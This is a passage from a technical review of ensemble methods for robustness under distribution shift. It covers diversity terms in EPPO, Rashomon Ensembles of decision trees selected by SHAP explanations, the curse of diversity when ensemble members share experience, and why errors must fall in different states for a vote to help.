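The diversity term added 0.44 in the earlier period and 0.10 in the later one. By Yang and colleagues' conversion, a gain of 0.44 is worth about 0.2 per cent a year if a fifth of the portfolio is traded each day. They don't report the spread between runs, so the gain of 0.10 could be noise.

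Training the averaged policy as a unit mattered much more. Without the loss for the averaged policy, EPPO did worse than a single policy in the earlier period, even with the diversity term active. Members that differ may produce actions that work poorly when combined, and this loss discourages that.

The diversity term changed the members' behaviour only slightly. In the earlier period, two members preferred different actions 15.9 per cent of the time with the term and 14.3 per cent without it.

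Some of the benefit may come from better learning in general, because the term also helped when the environment didn't change. On the Atari game *Alien*, EPPO scored 1,984 with the term and 1,173 without it. A vote among four separately trained policies scored only 678, compared with 1,175 for a single policy, but the four had to split the amount of experience that the single policy had.

### Choosing members by their explanations

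A researcher can also train many models and select a varied group, rather than training them to differ. Gross and colleagues did this in the taxi study by requiring the selected models to have different attribution rankings, but they didn't test whether this requirement helped. The closest test of such a rule is in *A 6 or a 9?* (Zuin and Veloso, 2025), which covers ordinary classification.

The "Rashomon Ensemble" method starts with about 100,000 decision trees, each trained on a random subset of the input features. It keeps the trees that perform about as well as a reference model and describes each by its SHAP values, a form of feature attribution. It then groups trees with similar explanations, takes a representative from each group and adds features that improve the ensemble.

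The Rashomon Ensemble was compared with other methods on nine public datasets by the probability of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one. It was clearly better than every competing method on one dataset, ahead by at most 0.005 on two, tied on one and behind on five. Zuin and Veloso attribute two of the larger losses to a shortage of good trees, which left few different explanations to choose from.

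Two tests on medical data involved a real shift. In one, the models learned to predict deaths among 453 COVID-19 patients at a Brazilian hospital and were then tested on 4,018 patients at another. In the other, they learned to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from 154 examinations in a geriatrics department and were then tested on 166 from a neurology department. The selected trees performed alike in training but unpredictably on the new patients. In both tests, the majority vote did better than the best individual tree.

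The medical tests had no control ensemble of trees with similar explanations, so they don't show that the selection rule caused the gain. Zuin and Veloso did run such a control on a dataset of telescope signals. Ensembles of trees picked at random from the whole set did worse than the full method, while ensembles with one random tree from each explanation group came closer to it. This supports choosing trees by explanation, but that test had no distribution shift.

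The Rashomon Ensemble usually held up best in further tests that added random noise to the inputs of several datasets. These tests favour the method because it uses the same kind of noise to choose its members.

Differences in explanation also matter more for these trees than for the taxi policies, because drift in a blood value can't change the output of a tree that never receives it. The taxi networks all received the job counter, so a change in it could still affect them, however low it ranked in their explanations. Training some taxi policies without certain inputs would be closer to what Zuin and Veloso did.

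### When members learn from one another's data

Diversity can also make the individual policies worse. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, studied ensembles in which ten agents take turns acting and all learn from the shared experience, so each agent produces only a tenth of the data it learns from. In most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks, a typical member did worse than an agent trained alone, even though both had access to the same amount of data. Voting or averaging often made up for the loss, but not always.

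To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on exactly the same batches of experience. One agent acted in 90 per cent of the episodes and the other in 10 per cent. The agent that rarely acted did much worse than its partner, by about as much as an ensemble member does worse than an agent trained alone. This is probably because an agent discovers its false expectations by acting on them, and it seldom sees those expectations tested when it learns from another agent's experience.

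Making the ensemble smaller or letting its members share more layers improved the individual agents but also made them more alike, so voting helped less. A larger replay buffer helped in some of the robot tasks but did little in most of the Atari games tested.

Lin and colleagues had more success with an extra training task in which each member learns to predict the others' estimates of future reward. With voting or averaging, these ensembles outperformed both single agents and ordinary ensembles.

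These experiments tested agents only in their training environments, so they don't show whether the members' differences would make up for the loss when the environment shifts. The problem also arises only when members share experience, so separately trained agents and distilled copies avoid it.

### The errors have to fall in different states

Diversity improves a vote only if the policies make mistakes in different states of the changed environment. Suppose three policies choose between two actions, and each is wrong in 30 per cent of states after a shift.

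| Where the errors fall | How often two members disagree | How often the vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three err in the same states | 0% | 30% |
| Each pair shares errors in 15% of states, where the third member is right | 30% | 45% |
| No two err in the same state | 60% | 0% |

When policies share errors in pairs instead of all making the same errors, they are more diverse but their vote is worse. Measuring disagreement alone can't show whether diversity improves the vote or worsens it.

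Current methods measure diversity under training conditions. SMERL compares visited states, EPPO compares action probabilities in those states, and the routing ensemble compares weights. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) searches for variants of an image classifier that keep its accuracy but give different predictions. It obtains about as much diversity as retraining does, with less computation. But variants that disagree on familiar images may still fail on the same unfamiliar ones.

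A researcher who can simulate likely changes could record where each policy fails and combine policies that fail in different cases. The researcher could also use the simulator to train a single policy on those changes, which may remove the need for an ensemble. Selecting among diverse policies makes more sense when the agent can run a few episodes in the changed environment but not enough to train there.
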